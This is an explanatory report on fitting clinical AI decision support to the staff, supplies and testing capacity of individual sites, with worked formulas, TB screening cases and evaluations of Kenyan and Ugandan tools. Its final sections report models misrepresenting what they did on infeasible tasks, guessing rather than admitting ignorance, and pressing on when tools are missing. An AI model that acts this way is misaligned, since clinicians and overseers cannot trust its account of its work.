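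### Stating the conditions a system is meant for

A site description is of limited use unless the developer also states what the system assumes about a site. Makers of self-driving vehicles do this with an operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It can limit place, weather, time of day and type of road. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft UN regulation required manufacturers to describe these conditions. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026.

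Engineers use the term "target operational domain" for the conditions a vehicle will actually meet where it is deployed. BSI (2023) notes that these may fall outside the design domain. A site description corresponds to the target domain, so comparing it with the developer's statement would expose a mismatch before anyone used the system. If the developer of a cancer system had listed "specialist nurses on the ward at all hours" as a condition, a community hospital could have seen that it did not qualify.

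AI developers have started to borrow the idea. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) calls for domain experts to state the deployment conditions, and the range of acceptable behaviour under them, before an evaluation. For a clinical system, those conditions would need to include supplies and staffing as well as language and medical field.

The comparison with vehicles fails in two ways. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a vehicle must detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. Advice software cannot detect an empty oxygen cylinder the way a car's sensors detect rain, so someone has to enter that information. A car can also usually pull over, but a nurse still has a patient to treat when the clinic falls outside the system's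 stated conditions.

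## Choosing the best action among those the site can carry out

With an accurate site description, a system can work out which courses of action are open to a clinic, but it still has to choose between them. A missing machine or nurse can rule out some options and also change which of the others is best. Taking the ranking that suits a rich hospital and crossing off the options the clinic can't carry out may therefore not leave the best one at the top.

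### The choice as a formula

The system should recommend the second-best action, a*:

a* = the a in F(x, s) with the highest E[U | a, x, s]

Here a is a whole course of action, x is the patient, s is the site, F(x, s) is the feasible set (every course of action the site can carry out for that patient), and E[U | a, x, s] is the expected benefit. The site enters the formula twice, because it determines both which plans are possible and how well each one works. The shortcut takes account of the site only once:

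a′ = the a in F(x, s) with the highest E[U | a, x, rich hospital]

The two formulas agree if none of the remaining options relied on the missing items. For example, a clinic without an MRI scanner can drop MRI from the options for examining a broken wrist and take an X-ray, which works as well there as at a clinic with a scanner. The formulas can disagree if a remaining option relied on something the clinic lacks. This is the theory of second best applied to a single patient.

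### A drug that needs monitoring

Suppose a clinic can choose between two drugs for a serious disease. Drug A is stronger, but its side effects are often fatal unless regular blood tests catch them early.

| | Disease controlled | Killed by side effects | Control × survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with monitoring | 70% | 3% | 0.68 |
| A without monitoring | 70% | 30% | 0.49 |
| B, with or without monitoring | 55% | 2% | 0.54 |

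The last column gives the chance that a patient survives the side effects and has the disease under control, assuming the two are independent. A is better where there is monitoring, and B is better where there isn't. A stock check would still pass A because the pharmacy has it. But the clinic can give A only without monitoring, and software that lists drugs instead of whole plans can't distinguish that from giving A with monitoring.

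The opposite mistake, over-restriction, also harms patients. If the clinic has monitoring but the system assumes it doesn't, about 14 fewer patients in every hundred survive with their disease controlled.

The shortcut requires only an inventory, whereas the full comparison requires an estimate of how each plan would turn out at the site. How often A kills patients without monitoring may be unknown, since its trials probably took place in hospitals that had monitoring. But the clinic doesn't need the exact figure. If d is the share of patients A kills, the two plans are equally good when 0.70 × (1 − d) = 0.54, so A is better only if d is below about 23%. A doctor who can't estimate d may still be confident that it is above or below 23%.

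That calculation treats death as no worse than uncontrolled disease, which few patients would accept. If living with uncontrolled disease is half as good as living with it controlled, A is better only if it kills fewer than about 11% of patients. The answer therefore depends on a value judgement that patients and clinicians should make, and a system should show them which value it used.

Monitoring may also work only some of the time. With the same half value for uncontrolled disease, A is better than B only if monitoring works for at least 72% of patients. The clinic therefore needs to know how often its blood tests are available in practice.

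### A hundred tests for a thousand people

The two drugs could be compared separately for each patient, but patients often share a limited resource. Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays 1,000 people for tuberculosis (TB), of whom 40 are ill. Software scores each X-ray, and anyone who scores above a threshold is supposed to have a sputum test, which in this example is always right. The clinic has 100 tests.

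| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | Cases found with 100 tests | Cases found with 400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 326 | 12 | 38 |
| High | 75% | 93% | 97 | 30 | 30 |

The low threshold flags 38 of the 40 people who are ill, along with 288 who are not. If the clinic tests 100 of these 326 at random, it can expect to find 100 × 38/326, or about 12 cases. The high threshold misses ten people who are ill, but the clinic can test everyone flagged and so find the other 30. The low threshold becomes better once the clinic has more than about 257 tests.

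Testing at random is wasteful. If staff tested the highest scorers first, they would find the same 30 cases under either threshold, because the high threshold flags the highest scorers. But they would need everyone's score before the first test, and a mobile clinic usually has to decide whether to test someone while that person is still there.

Statisticians often judge a prediction model by its net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of true cases found:

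net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people

The weight w is the harm of one unnecessary test relative to the benefit of finding one case. A programme willing to do 50 tests to find one case has a w of 1/49. With unlimited tests, the net benefit per 1,000 people is 32.1 for the low threshold and 28.6 for the high one, so the low threshold looks better. With only 100 tests available, the low threshold's net benefit falls to 9.9, while the high threshold's stays at 28.6.

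Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define "realized net benefit" as the net benefit after allowing for limited capacity, and give formulas for calculating it before a model is used. In one hypothetical case, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. The limit reduces the net benefit and changes the best way to allocate the beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but a false alarm then does more harm because it also takes a bed from surgery. A TB programme could do something similar by paying a private laboratory for extra tests and reserving them for people with very high scores.

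Sometimes the best action is to keep the last bed empty for a patient who may need it more. *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* models a unit that is running out of beds, and the resulting policies include keeping some free for emergencies inside the hospital. A rural clinic with one oxygen concentrator faces the same problem when a mildly ill child arrives first, because a sicker patient may need it later.

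A more accurate model also helps a site make better use of scarce capacity. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for choosing which hospital patients should see a provider who tries to prevent readmissions. The provider saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the model with an AUC of 0.85 correctly predicted many more readmissions than the one with an AUC of 0.73. That model relied on laboratory results, so a site without a good laboratory might be unable to use it.

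### Setting the threshold for X-ray software

Real TB programmes face this choice. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended X-ray software for TB screening since 2021 and approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In the evaluations that WHO reviewed, the same software at the same threshold varied substantially in accuracy between settings. WHO therefore considers it essential to set the threshold separately for each setting and population.

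WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains how to choose a threshold. A programme X-rays a sample of the people it plans to screen, gives all of them a confirmatory test, and compares the results at every possible threshold. In the toolkit's invented prison example, where each test costs $20, a threshold of 10 misses 14 of roughly 3,000 cases and costs about $1.8 million. Raising the threshold to 99 cuts the cost to about $63,000 but misses 93% of the cases.

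The toolkit mentions that the budget or the supply of consumables may influence the threshold, but its calculation includes the cost of a test for everyone the software flags. A programme with a fixed number of tests has to add that limit itself. The study would also have to enrol 16,150 people where 2% of people have TB and the programme expects 70% sensitivity.

Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection* lists cheaper methods, such as starting with a published threshold and adjusting it as results come in. It names testing capacity as a factor to consider. It also notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software. A clinic whose testing machine has just broken down therefore can't change the threshold itself.

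*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières set its software's threshold for flagging people to fit its capacity in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. An X-ray truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could accept 30 samples a day from people the software flagged. The software could therefore refer at most 35% of those screened. Referring more would have delayed the results, and many people in Tondo move often for work, so some would have left before staff could reach them.

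The team began by running the software on 641 old X-rays. Radiologists had referred 35% of the people X-rayed, and a threshold of about 27 would have referred the same share. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases, but after two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so they raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again to 32, because only 1.5% of samples from people scoring 28 to 31 had tested positive. In the data collected by then, the second change would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88.

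These figures overstate every threshold's sensitivity, because the 340 cases include only people who scored at least 28. Few people who scored lower were tested, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed among them.

The laboratory could already handle the referrals at 28, so capacity did not force the change to 32. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how else the laboratory could use the tests. At 28, the programme used 402 more tests than at 32 and found seven more cases, or about 57 extra tests for each extra case. A health department official said that the laboratory's machines served 44 health centres. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, 10–20% of people who go to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of TB typically have the disease. If the laboratory used the 402 tests on such patients, it might find 40 to 80 cases instead of seven.

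The team also increased capacity by buying two more testing machines and hiring two technicians. A system that treats today's limits as permanent would never suggest this. Estimating how much benefit is lost to a limit can help justify the expense. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* estimated that a shortage of laboratory staff reduced the value of one precision-medicine test by £808,746. A health service could compare a figure like that with the cost of hiring more staff.

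### When a test is worth ordering

Ordering a test is also an action, and its benefit usually comes from what staff do with the result:

value of a test = expected benefit of the best feasible plan after seeing the result − expected benefit of the best feasible plan without it − cost of the test

If every possible test result leads to the same plan, the first two terms are equal and the test has negative net value. This is true of the three-day blood count at the hypothetical rural clinic when the patient is a child who may have sepsis.

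This reasoning is much older than AI. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner (WHO, 1968), gives ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease. Two of them are that the disease should have an accepted treatment and that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. Screening for a disease that can be treated only in another country would fail the facilities criterion. The Thai eye screening programme could also fail it if most of the patients it referred never got an appointment.

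Wilson and Jungner were writing about screening, in which a health service approaches people who may feel well. The case for testing is stronger when a sick patient has asked for help. Even if the clinic cannot cure her, a diagnosis may let her stop taking a useless drug, protect her family from an infection or plan for the future. The formula should include these benefits, which a system that counts only treatment would miss. Applying the two criteria too strictly could also prevent services from improving, because a ministry is unlikely to pay to treat a disease that nobody has counted.

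### When to refer

Referral to another hospital belongs in the feasible set, but its value depends on what happens after the patient leaves. In the drug example, suppose the district hospital can give drug A with monitoring. If patients who never arrive get no treatment, and the journey itself does no harm, referral beats giving drug B at the clinic when

0.68 × q > 0.54

where q is the share of referred patients who reach the hospital and get the treatment. That requires about 79% of them. It may be a realistic target for a clinic next to a bus route, but less so for the invented rural clinic in the rainy season.

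It may be better for the clinic to start drug B immediately and also refer the patient, so that anyone who never reaches the hospital still has some treatment. A system that offers only "treat here" or "refer" excludes this option. Combining the two is not always safe, because treatment at the clinic can delay the journey and the first drug may interfere with one given at the hospital.

The system should also account for the hospital's capacity, not only the patient's chance of arriving. When a specialist already has more patients than appointments, each newly referred patient either waits or takes someone else's place. The system should then refer the patients who would gain most, so it needs information about the queue as well as the patient.

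### Choosing tests under a budget

A clinic that can afford only a few tests for each patient has to decide which to do first, and the best second test may depend on the first result. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes ACTMED, a method that uses a language model to help with this choice.

The model first estimates the probability p that the patient has a particular disease. For each test not yet done, it imagines several plausible results for this patient and estimates a new probability p′ after each one. ACTMED then calculates how far each result would move the estimate:

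p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The average over the imagined results is the test's expected information gain. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, a result that raises the estimate to 80% contributes 0.53, one that lowers it to 10% contributes 0.12, and one that leaves it unchanged contributes nothing. ACTMED divides each test's gain by a measure of its cost and suggests the test with the highest score. The clinician decides whether to do the test and enters the real result. This repeats until no remaining test seems likely to change the estimate enough.

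In one hepatitis C case, a blood test for the liver enzyme AST had an expected gain of 0.316, the highest of ten tests. Once its result was known, no other test had an expected gain above 0.028. A clinic following a fixed list of three tests would have paid for two that were expected to add very little information.

The researchers tested ACTMED on data about hepatitis C, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, allowing three tests per patient. For hepatitis and diabetes, it was more accurate than choosing tests at random, using the same three for everyone, letting the language model choose without the calculation, or even giving the model every test result. Without the calculation, the model tended to pick the same generally useful tests for every patient. For kidney disease, nearly every method did well. With the strictest stopping rule, ACTMED needed 1.0 to 2.3 tests on average, depending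 on the disease and the model. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged its choices and its revised risk estimates reasonable in 94.5% of cases.

The evidence comes from only about 1,000 patients, whose records already contained the test results. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are old, so current ones might predict test results more accurately.

ACTMED's treatment of cost needs work before a poor clinic could rely on it. The researchers gave every test the same cost because realistic costs would have required expert advice, so the experiments do not show how well the method balances information against cost. Its formula divides by the logarithm of the cost. If cost is in dollars, a $100 test needs only twice the information of a $10 test to get the same score, even though it would use up the whole budget of a clinic with $100 to spend. ACTMED also considers tests one at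 a time, so it may overlook two tests that reveal little separately but a lot together.

A more basic problem is that ACTMED scores tests by how much they reveal about the diagnosis, regardless of what the clinic can do about it. A test could score highly by distinguishing between two diseases that the clinic would treat with the same drug. To adapt ACTMED to a site, a developer would have to consider only tests whose results arrive in time, then rank them by how much they would improve the outcome of the best treatment the site can provide. That requires estimates of how well each treatment works there, which are harder to obtain than test prices.

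### Guidelines written for different levels of resources

Medical experts have already made some of these choices by hand. The Breast Health Global Initiative, an international group that began work in the early 2000s, sorts breast cancer care into four levels of resources: basic, limited, enhanced and maximal. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) uses the same levels in some of its guidelines, which are called resource-stratified guidelines.

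When a treatment is unavailable, the best guidelines also reconsider the treatments that depend on it. Hospitals in rich countries often treat breast cancer by removing only the tumour, then using radiotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. In a large American trial with 20 years of follow-up, cancer returned in the same breast in 14% of women who had radiotherapy after this operation and 39% of those who did not. The Breast Health Global Initiative therefore recommends removing the whole breast where radiotherapy is unavailable. Only deleting radiotherapy from the rich-country plan would leave women with the smaller operation and a higher risk of the cancer returning.

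ASCO's 2016 guideline on invasive cervical cancer advises hospitals without chemotherapy not to delay radiotherapy because of the shortage. For hospitals without radiotherapy, it suggests that removing the womb may be an option, even at some stages that a well-equipped hospital would treat with radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. An inventory alone doesn't show that the first shortage leaves the main treatment unchanged while the second can mean replacing it.

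These guidelines are a good source for an AI system, but four levels cannot describe every hospital. A hospital might have a radiotherapy machine but no pathologist, which makes it enhanced for one service and basic for another. Choosing a level separately for each service helps, but it can produce combinations that the experts never considered. Much of the advice for the lower levels also rests on expert opinion, because researchers have run few trials in those settings. Experts take years to revise guidelines, so the guidelines cannot keep up with sudden changes such as a machine breaking down.

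GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that WHO and many other organisations use to write guidelines, handles resources differently. Under its framework, a panel considers a treatment's benefits, harms and costs, its effect on fairness, whether people would accept it, and whether it is feasible to implement. On feasibility, the panel can answer anywhere from "no" to "yes", or choose "varies" or "don't know". It then makes a strong recommendation, which should suit nearly everyone, or a conditional one, where the right choice depends more on circumstances.

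WHO (2021) made its recommendation on TB X-ray software conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It also said that feasibility depends heavily on the setting, because the software needs digital X-ray equipment, a stable internet connection and maintenance. A system that retrieves only the recommendation would miss these conditions.

GRADE requires panels to consider feasibility but has no formula for weighing it against the other criteria. Panels also usually judge feasibility once, for a whole country or the world. A judgment of "varies" may be accurate at that scale, but each clinic must still decide whether the treatment is feasible there and what to do if it isn't.

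## Getting a language model to use the site description

A language model may not act on a site description it has been given. When asked about a child with pneumonia, for example, it may still assume that oxygen is available. The table lists six main ways developers can counter this, roughly in order of effort, except that the final check can follow any of the others.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails | How the failure shows |
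|---|---|---|---|
| State the setting in the prompt | A short description of the site | The description goes out of date, or the model overlooks part of it | Staff get advice they cannot follow |
| Ask the health worker | A little time during each visit | The model does not notice that it needs to ask | The plan rests on an unstated assumption |
| Retrieve local guidelines and stock records | Searchable documents and current records | Right page, wrong patient; old stock entry | Staff can check the cited page or the entry's date |
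| Learn corrections from local cases | Past cases with the treatment chosen | The system copies local mistakes and past shortages | Barely, until someone reads the learned rules |
| Retrain the model | Many labelled cases, computing power, specialist staff | Old facts stay in the model; other skills may get worse | Only in tests before and after |
| Check the answer against permitted actions | A list of actions and what each requires | The check passes an unsafe remainder or blocks an available option | A log shows what it blocked, but not what it wrongly passed |

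### A localised prompt in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as interns. Penda's decision support tool, AI Consult, began as GPT-4 with a localised prompt. Penda did not fine-tune the model, and the system retrieved no documents. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this first version, which clinicians used from February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose one of several prompts, such as one for a short summary or a management plan. The software then sent the details of the visit to GPT-4, without identifying the patient.

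Penda's team tried the prompts on representative cases before launch and concluded that describing the local context was the most important safeguard. They also found that overly long instructions made the answers narrower and less accurate. The paper gives no figures for this, and newer models handle long instructions better than GPT-4 did, but the finding is still a reason not to paste a whole site description into every request. For a feverish child at the invented rural clinic, the model needs the entries on malaria tests, antibiotics, oxygen, staff and travel, but probably not the one on surgery.

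The localised prompt did not prevent every infeasible recommendation. One clinician said that AI Consult sometimes suggested drugs that were unavailable in Kenya, or tests that clinics at that level rarely do. Four said that it misidentified medicines, for example by treating a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. A stock list full of local brand names could cause the same mistake. The clinicians described these faults in interviews. Ratings from the tool's feedback button would hardly have revealed them, since 99.5% were positive.

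*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of Penda's decision support tool, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs in the background on GPT-4o and reviews the record whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis. The prompt contains facts about Penda, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns an alert level, a reason and a suggested action, and the clinician makes the decision. Penda can switch to another model without rewriting the rest of the system.

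During the first month, the team used staff surveys and group discussions to stop this version of the tool from prompting for tests that Penda does not have and for history that its clinicians do not routinely take. Early testing had also produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too much change to how the clinics worked, so the team chose a more lenient threshold. This was probably sensible in a busy clinic, but the tool no longer gave red alerts for some incomplete histories, and a clinic with more time might be able to take fuller ones.

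Complaints from staff correct infeasible advice more reliably than they correct over-restriction. A clinician notices when the software requests a test that the clinic lacks, but can't tell when it omits a test because the prompt wrongly ruled it out.

One description can serve all of Penda's clinics fairly well because each has a laboratory and pharmacy on site. A ministry with 500 health posts would need software that inserts each post's own entries.

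Some of those posts would also have to run a small model on their own computers because they lack a reliable connection. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns against choosing such a model for its consistency, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. If a model gives the same answer to several wordings of a question, that is therefore only weak evidence that it has used the site description.

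### Asking the health worker

One of the neurologists who reviewed the Ugandan epilepsy cases for Rajesh and colleagues suggested an approach that requires no database, in which the clinician enters, before each visit, the drugs that the clinic has and the patient can afford.

A system that relies on the model to request these facts will miss many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information, GPT-5's reasoning model held back on only 53% of the questions it should not have answered. It is safer for ordinary software to find the unknown or expired entries that a plan depends on and ask the health worker about them.

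The questions have to come early. Penda first considered running AI Consult when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable changing them. The questions also have to be few, and limited to those whose answers could change the plan, because Penda found that clinicians may begin to ignore a tool that interrupts too often.

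### National protocols for newborn care

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents or records and giving the model the relevant passages. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in AIFYA, a tablet tool for public hospitals in rural Bungoma County, Kenya. AIFYA combines a fine-tuned model based on GPT-4 with a knowledge base drawn from Kenya's newborn and paediatric protocols.

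A health worker enters details such as the baby's vital signs and gestational age, and receives a checklist of recommendations, each linked to the exact page of the protocol. Staff must accept, change or reject every recommendation before continuing. Separate calculators check that doses are within range for the baby's weight.

Two neonatologists assessed AIFYA's recommendations in 118 scenarios, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated 88 recommendations (75%) correct, 18 partly correct and 12 incorrect. The citations were correct in 113 scenarios (96%), so at least 25 of the 30 partly correct or incorrect recommendations cited an appropriate page. In a separate review of 40 difficult dosing cases, most discrepancies concerned adjusting doses for extremely premature babies. A nurse can use a link to the protocol to confirm that a rule exists, but she still has to judge whether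 it fits the baby.

AIFYA follows national policy more closely than the first version of AI Consult did, but it has no more information about which drugs are in stock. Kuria and colleagues describe no connection to stock records. The reviewers compared the advice with the protocols, so they could have rated a recommendation correct even if the hospital had run out of the drug. The tool allows for poor internet access, and staff completed 35% of sessions offline. The paper does not explain how a model based on GPT-4 produced advice in those sessions.

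Adding stock records would require software to match the storeroom's drug names with the model's. Rajesh and colleagues had a similar problem with clinic notes. They used a language model to convert brand names, abbreviations and spelling variants into standard drug names, then checked every patient's record by hand. The software should also pass on the date of each stock entry.

Good reference material can partly make up for a model's small size. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* tested models on multiple-choice medical questions. When given high-quality reference text, models with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well as fine-tuned models with 27 billion, using roughly a tenth of the computation. This would help a hospital that has to run the model on its own hardware, although choosing from a list of answers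 is easier than drawing up a treatment plan.

### Learning from past prescriptions in Uganda

If nobody has written down how local doctors prescribe, a system can try to infer it from their past decisions. Rajesh and colleagues built a method called MANANA to do this for child epilepsy care in Uganda. It leaves the model unchanged and instead learns a set of written instructions from 50 patients at one centre, with three visits each. The same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, performs three roles:

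1. The Predictor reads the patient's notes up to the moment of prescribing, together with the instructions learned so far. It proposes three regimens, each a drug or combination of drugs from a list of ten.
2. The Inspector compares these with the doctor's actual prescription. It writes a report on any error and proposes one lesson, which goes into a permanent file.
3. After every ten visits, the Architect looks for lessons that recur in the file. It may add one rule to the instructions, but only if at least two visits support it.

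The cycle runs 15 times. One learned rule is to add levetiracetam before changing carbamazepine if the child tolerates carbamazepine but it only partly controls focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain. In a more elaborate version, the Architect instead creates, edits and removes specialist prompts, and usually keeps no more than five. Each prompt extracts one kind of information from the notes for the Predictor to use.

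Requiring two supporting visits keeps one unusual patient from producing a general rule. Without this requirement, the simpler version's agreement with doctors on first visits at a second Ugandan centre fell from 72.1% to 61.2%. Pasting the raw cases into the prompt gave worse results than the learned rules at both centres, which fits Penda's experience with long instructions.

Each round produces a slightly different prompt. MANANA keeps the five that did best on 20 other patients and averages their suggestions, so that its confidence in a regimen y is

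confidence(y) = Σₖ wₖ · cₖ(y)

Here wₖ is the weight of prompt k, which is larger for prompts that did better on those 20 patients, and the weights add up to 1. The value of cₖ(y) is 0.85 if y is prompt k's first choice, 0.11 if it is the second, 0.04 if it is the third and 0 otherwise. Suppose the five prompts have equal weights. If valproate is the first choice of four prompts and the second choice of the fifth, the confidence in valproate is (4 × 0.85 + 0.11) / 5, or about 70%.

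With this averaging, MANANA's top suggestion matched the doctor's regimen in 70% of cases at the first centre and 75% at the second. The corresponding figures were 66% and 73% when the same learned prompts decided by majority vote, so averaging itself added little. Most of the improvement over an unadapted model came from the prompts. This table shows how often any of three suggestions matched the doctor's regimen at a first visit, before any averaging:

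| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.1% | 44.5% |
| Prompt written with clinicians' help | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| MANANA, version with specialist prompts | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Specialist prompts designed from neurologists' feedback | 79.5% | 71.5% |

The prompt written with clinicians' help achieved nearly three-quarters of MANANA's gain over the plain prompt. A clinic with a willing specialist but no usable records could start with a prompt like this, though the neurologists still found "Western prescribing defaults" in the model's reasoning when it was used. Prompts based on the neurologists' feedback did about as well as MANANA, so a developer can use either experts' time or past cases.

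Averaging is more useful for deciding which patients a specialist should see. In the half of cases where MANANA was most confident, its top suggestion matched the doctor's regimen 90% of the time at the first centre and 95% at the second. In the other half, agreement must have been only about 50% and 55%. Rajesh and colleagues propose sending those cases to a specialist, and they note that a clinic would have to set the cut-off in advance. A rural health post may have no specialist within reach, and a nurse there would still have to decide what to do when the model's confidence is low.

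### What agreement with local doctors is worth

All of MANANA's scores measure agreement with doctors' prescriptions, and a program that always repeated the last prescription would also score well. At second and third visits, it would have agreed 85.1% of the time at the first centre and 76.6% at the second, because doctors left the drugs unchanged that often. In the same analysis, at least one of MANANA's three suggestions matched the prescription in 81.7% of cases at the first centre and 83.5% at the second. When the doctor changed the drugs, the figures were only 39.0% and 55.6%.

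Agreement is also weak evidence of whether patients benefited. Rajesh and colleagues separately analysed visits where the notes recorded fewer seizures or none, and found 86.0% agreement. But these were 92% of the later visits at the first centre that had any record of seizure frequency, so the analysis hardly separates good results from bad ones. The record also covered the period before the visit, so it could not show whether the new prescription worked.

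The Inspector is given the doctor's prescription but often not the reason for it, so MANANA may learn choices forced by past shortages along with clinical judgment. It could also learn a common prescribing mistake. A developer can reduce the risk from shortages by recording what was in stock at each past visit and marking the prescriptions that a shortage explains. Information about current stock should then come from the site description, not from the learned rules.

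MANANA's rules are short and in plain language, so a local doctor can read them and delete the bad ones. Someone does need to read them, because TextGrad, another method in the comparison, added claims about stocks and relative costs to its instructions that it could not have learned from the prescriptions. TextGrad rewrites a single long instruction after each batch of cases.

Some of MANANA's gain may be unrelated to Uganda. The researchers also tested it on records from an American hospital, where Western prescribing habits should be an advantage. With the plain prompt, at least one of three suggestions matched the doctor's choice in only 36.0% of admissions, about the same as at first visits to the first Ugandan centre. MANANA raised this to 47.3%. The comparison is rough because the American patients were mostly adults and the task was somewhat different, but it suggests that MANANA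 learns how a particular set of records works as well as what is special about local care.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning needs more data and expertise than the other methods. Li and colleagues warn that it can fit the model too closely to a narrow task and make it worse at others. Hospitals often cannot share a model fine-tuned on patient records, because it may reveal those records.

The Ugandan results give little reason to start with retraining, since none of the three models with extra medical training matched the general model given MANANA's instructions. That training covered medicine generally, so the results do not show how well retraining on Ugandan cases would work. AIFYA uses a fine-tuned model, but Kuria and colleagues did not compare it with an untuned one.

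Retraining is a poor way to teach a model about stock. If a model learns in March that ceftriaxone has run out, a storekeeper cannot update the model when the drug is back in stock in April. Retraining makes more sense for things that change slowly, such as local languages and patterns of disease.

### Checking the answer before anyone sees it

The simplest check is to compare every drug and test in the answer with a list of what the site can provide. Restricting MANANA to ten drugs has a similar effect, and AIFYA's calculators do the same for doses. These checks work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

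Checking a plan one item at a time and deleting whatever is unavailable can still leave an unsafe plan, such as rapid fluids without a ventilator. The list should therefore contain whole courses of action and everything each one requires. If something is missing, the software should send the plan back for revision instead of deleting one line. The Ugandan system based on neurologists' feedback does this for drug safety. One prompt checks the proposed regimens for dosing and interactions, and any concerns go back to the prompt that wrote the regimens.

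A developer could have the model draft a plan and list the resources it depends on, including those for monitoring and follow-up. Software would look up each item in the site description and report any that were missing or out of date, and the model would then revise the plan. This would also keep the prompt short, since it wouldn't have to include the whole site description. The main weakness is that the model may leave something off its list, such as night nurses, and the software would then not check for it. For treatments that are dangerous without support, clinicians should write the list of requirements instead.

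### Context switching

Li and colleagues want models that need less of this work. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, population, available data or local practice as it answers, without retraining. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, presents this as a way to serve an unlimited number of settings.

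Li and colleagues conclude that models should recognise the context for themselves, because current methods have limits. Prompting depends on the skill and time of whoever writes the prompt, and staff in an emergency department or rural clinic have little chance to revise it. Retrieval works only if someone has already collected good material about the setting, which is often lacking for poor regions. Fine-tuning needs labelled data that rarely cover every group of patients. Li and colleagues suggest alternatives such as directing each question to specialised components or rewarding reasoning that takes local constraints into account. In one of their examples, a model recommends admitting a patient to hospital where outpatient follow-up is hard to get.

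This paper is a proposal without experiments, and its clinical cases are hypothetical. Its account of the difficulties is mostly convincing, but its claim that current models typically recall facts instead of reasoning no longer holds for the strongest models. MANANA's results also suggest that prompting can achieve more than the paper says it can.

Better reasoning would help a model use a site description but could not replace it. A model cannot tell from a child's symptoms that the clinic's oxygen concentrator broke this morning. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with severe symptoms has not seen a cancer specialist, perhaps because of distance, childcare or work. The paper proposes a chatbot that monitors her symptoms at home and keeps the medical team informed. This takes account of her circumstances, but she still needs to reach the specialist.

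### Training a model to admit what it cannot do

A model that finds no feasible way to do what the user asks should report that instead of inventing one. Ordinary training can discourage this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that a common method of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its answers earn, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then never scores worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs λ and declining to answer earns 0, answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

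p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The paper found that leading models rarely declined to answer even when told of a penalty that large, and concluded that they need different training instead of different instructions. The result is less damning than it sounds because the test used school mathematics problems, which these models usually get right.

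OpenAI tried such training with GPT-5. According to OpenAI, it gave the reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model lacked. In other tasks, the tools were broken or the user's request referred to a missing image. OpenAI then measured how often the model's response misrepresented what it had done or thought, and compared it with its predecessor, o3:

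| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differed in other ways, so the training on infeasible tasks may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. The main limitation for a clinic is that these tasks were infeasible for the model itself, rather than for its user. A model may report that its own web search has failed and still recommend a CT scan to a nurse who has no scanner.

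Later work suggests that the problem is not solved. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, collected successful runs of AI agents on various tasks, identified the tools that every successful approach relied on, and then removed those tools. The worst of nine models carried on with 73.9% of the tasks this made infeasible. Systems with several cooperating agents made this mistake much less often.

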